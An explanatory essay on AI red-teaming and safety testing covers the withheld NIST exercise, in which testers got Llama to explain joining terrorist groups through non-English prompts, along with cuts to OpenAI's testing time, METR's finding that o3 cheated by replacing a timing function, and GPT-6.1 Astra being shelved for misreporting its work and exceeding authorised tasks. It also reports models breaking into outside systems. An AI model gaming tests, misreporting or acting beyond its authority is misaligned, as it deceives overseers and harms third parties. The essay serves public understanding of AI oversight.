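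In October 2024, volunteers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI products in an exercise linked to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They wrote a report, but NIST did not publish it.

The organisers described the exercise's design a year later in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). The exercise followed an online qualifier in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make one application give harmful food advice, another invent travel information and a third reveal the endings of films and television programmes. The organisers then chose an in-person red team from the 30 highest scorers.

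That team met during CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and computer security held from 24 to 26 October. Working in two groups, the red-teamers tried to produce six categories of harmful behaviour in products submitted by four companies. They then tested the government's own guidance by assessing how useful a NIST guide to the risks of generative AI had been for the task.

Kennedy and colleagues name the non-profit Humane Intelligence as one organiser and call the other an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". In August 2025, Wired identified the partner as NIST, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The Decoder reports about 40 participants, perhaps because it includes people who were not on the selected red team. The targets were Meta's Llama language model, Synthesia's avatar generator, the AI model-building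 platform Anote, and a security product from Robust Intelligence.

When the red-teamers wrote in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu, they could get Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups. They got other products to disclose personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. They also found some of the categories in NIST's guide too vague to use. The figure of 139 is a count of methods, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed or how many of the methods were variations on one trick.

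In *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, a participant confirmed that the report "was never published". The post notes that this was in January 2025 and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.

The motive is harder to establish. Unnamed people told Wired that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, the officials may have anticipated the new government's objections without any order from it. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. One participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity was the reason. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent department, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

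In an AI plan published in July 2025, the Trump administration called for this kind of red teaming and also for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its framework. The administration evidently objected to some of the ideas in NIST's guidance, but not to red teaming itself.

NIST has since published other red-team results. NIST (2025) reported on the pilot programme that had included the online qualifier, and printed the instructions given to its red-teamers. They tried to get an application to reveal the end of a television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. Annotators reviewed 508 conversations. In a calibrated set of 267 judgements, they decided that the application had broken its rules in 49, or about 18 per cent. The pilot covered ordinary use and fixed prompts as well as attacks, so this figure isn't an attack success rate. NIST separately describes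 a later red-teaming competition, in which some attacks worked against several models.

Politics did not stop publication of the pilot report, which dealt with spoilers, recipes and travel plans and labelled its applications A, B and C. The withheld report dealt with terrorism and personal data in products from companies that the press could name. Any of those differences might explain the decision to withhold it, as might the timing. The companies had representatives at the exercise, so they could have begun repairs without the report. Other developers had no such opportunity, and people who relied on NIST's guide did not learn which parts the testers had found unusable.

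### From six months to a few days

In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI gave its outside red team six months with GPT-4. The Financial Times (2023) reported that one member, the chemical engineer Andrew White, had used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and then to find somewhere to have it made. OpenAI changed how the model behaved before releasing it more widely.

In April 2025 the same newspaper reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its new models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that no law required the companies to tell the public what their models could do. The many outlets that repeated the story all relied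 on the one newspaper report, whose sources were mostly unnamed.

OpenAI replied mainly that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson referred it to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging dangerous capabilities.

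METR's experience with OpenAI's o3 model is better documented. METR evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" and used only simple software to help it carry out tasks, according to METR's statement in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would bring out higher performance. METR had three weeks, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. A later correction, reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, explains that METR did not mean it had less time than for the earlier model o1. Some readers had taken the statement as confirmation that OpenAI had cut METR's time.

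Three weeks was long enough to find a serious fault in o3. It cheated in about 1 to 2 per cent of test cases. In one timed task, for example, it replaced the timing function so that a program that had done little work appeared to run extremely fast.

The length of a testing period is only a rough measure of how much testing was done. Suppose a fault takes one tester 100 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. A tester working a 40-hour week has about a 33 per cent chance of finding it (1 − e^−0.4). Twenty-five testers working independently for that week are almost certain to find it, and so is one tester working for 25 weeks. A company can therefore make up for some lost time by hiring more people or running more automated attacks. But the developer also has to repair the fault and test the repair, and that work can't start until someone has found the fault.

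Automation is harder to use as an answer to the newspaper's other complaints. OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to test whether somebody could adapt them for misuse, such as developing biological weapons. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no standard required such training in every case and that it documented its methods openly. That is a fair defence against a charge of secrecy, but a test of an old model still doesn't show what a newer one could do.

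A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model still in training. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It could support that claim with little extra work by repeating a sample of the tests on the version it releases.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had shown more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking users first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

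Feffer and colleagues studied six red-team exercises in 2024 and found none that had led to this kind of decision to withhold a model. The decision also disrupted OpenAI's plans, since the company had intended the model for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. It made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference.

Little of the evidence behind the decision is public. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the press did not learn which two, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard for passing and judged the result. The reports don't establish that a red team found the faults, since "internal testing" also covers routine evaluations.

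The timing may have mattered too. Since July, OpenAI models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face and reached an Australian health database, and a week earlier the company had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving outside tools. A release would have been awkward even with better test results. The decision was still sensible, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have made it without these events.

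The decision also concerned release to users. A model that goes beyond its instructions can cause trouble for the company's own employees when they use it, so shelving the product addresses only part of the risk.

An outside test could strengthen the public evidence about a model, provided the report gave the test conditions. In a hypothetical example, testers switch off a model's safeguards and find that it attacks computers outside its task in 20 per cent of simulated runs, against 5 per cent for its predecessor. If safeguards would stop 95 per cent of these attacks, the rates fall to 1 per cent and 0.25 per cent. The higher rates measure each model's tendency to attack without safeguards, while the lower ones are closer to what a customer would face. The newer model is still four times as likely to attack, so a failure of its safeguards would matter more.

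### Pledges, government review and legal duties

On 4 August 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta went to the White House to review a new US government framework for testing AI models before release, according to The Spectator's *Moonshot*. The government would have 30 days to examine a model and test how well it can break into computers. Participation is voluntary, and most of the framework is classified.

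Thirty days is much longer than some testers reportedly had in 2025, and a government has powers that a hired tester lacks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79* warns that the framework may become mandatory in practice, because officials have already tried to restrict access to advanced models by other means, including export controls. A company that expects the government to use those powers might reasonably hesitate to ignore an unfavourable review, even though the scheme is voluntary.

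The secrecy has critics who disagree about how much regulation there should be. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of advanced AI in a civilian framework, wants the public to be able to see and question the work. There is good reason to keep the test tasks secret, since publishing them could teach an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. There is less reason to hide the procedure. When it is hidden, a small developer can't tell what result would delay its model, and outsiders can't tell whether a large developer received an easier review.

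In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could ease problems of access and time because they could follow a model through training instead of waiting for a nearly finished version. The influence of their findings would depend on who pays them, whether they may publish without permission, and whom they can tell if managers overrule them. Under publication terms like those OpenAI printed in 2025, an embedded evaluator could say no more in public than an ordinary tester, despite having seen more.

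Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. By early October, the accord and the pledge on embedded evaluators were only weeks old. A company could abandon either one under commercial pressure, when testers are most likely to need protection.

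An Illinois law makes outside audits of AI developers mandatory rather than voluntary. How well it protects a red team's findings depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who confirms only that a developer followed its own testing procedure could approve a company that found a fault, recorded it properly and released the model without fixing it. The Pentagon's auditors found a similar problem in 2012, when military cyber teams had obeyed their rules of engagement but some of the faults they reported were still there. It would be more useful for auditors to sample the red team's findings and ask who received each one, what that person decided and whether a repair worked.
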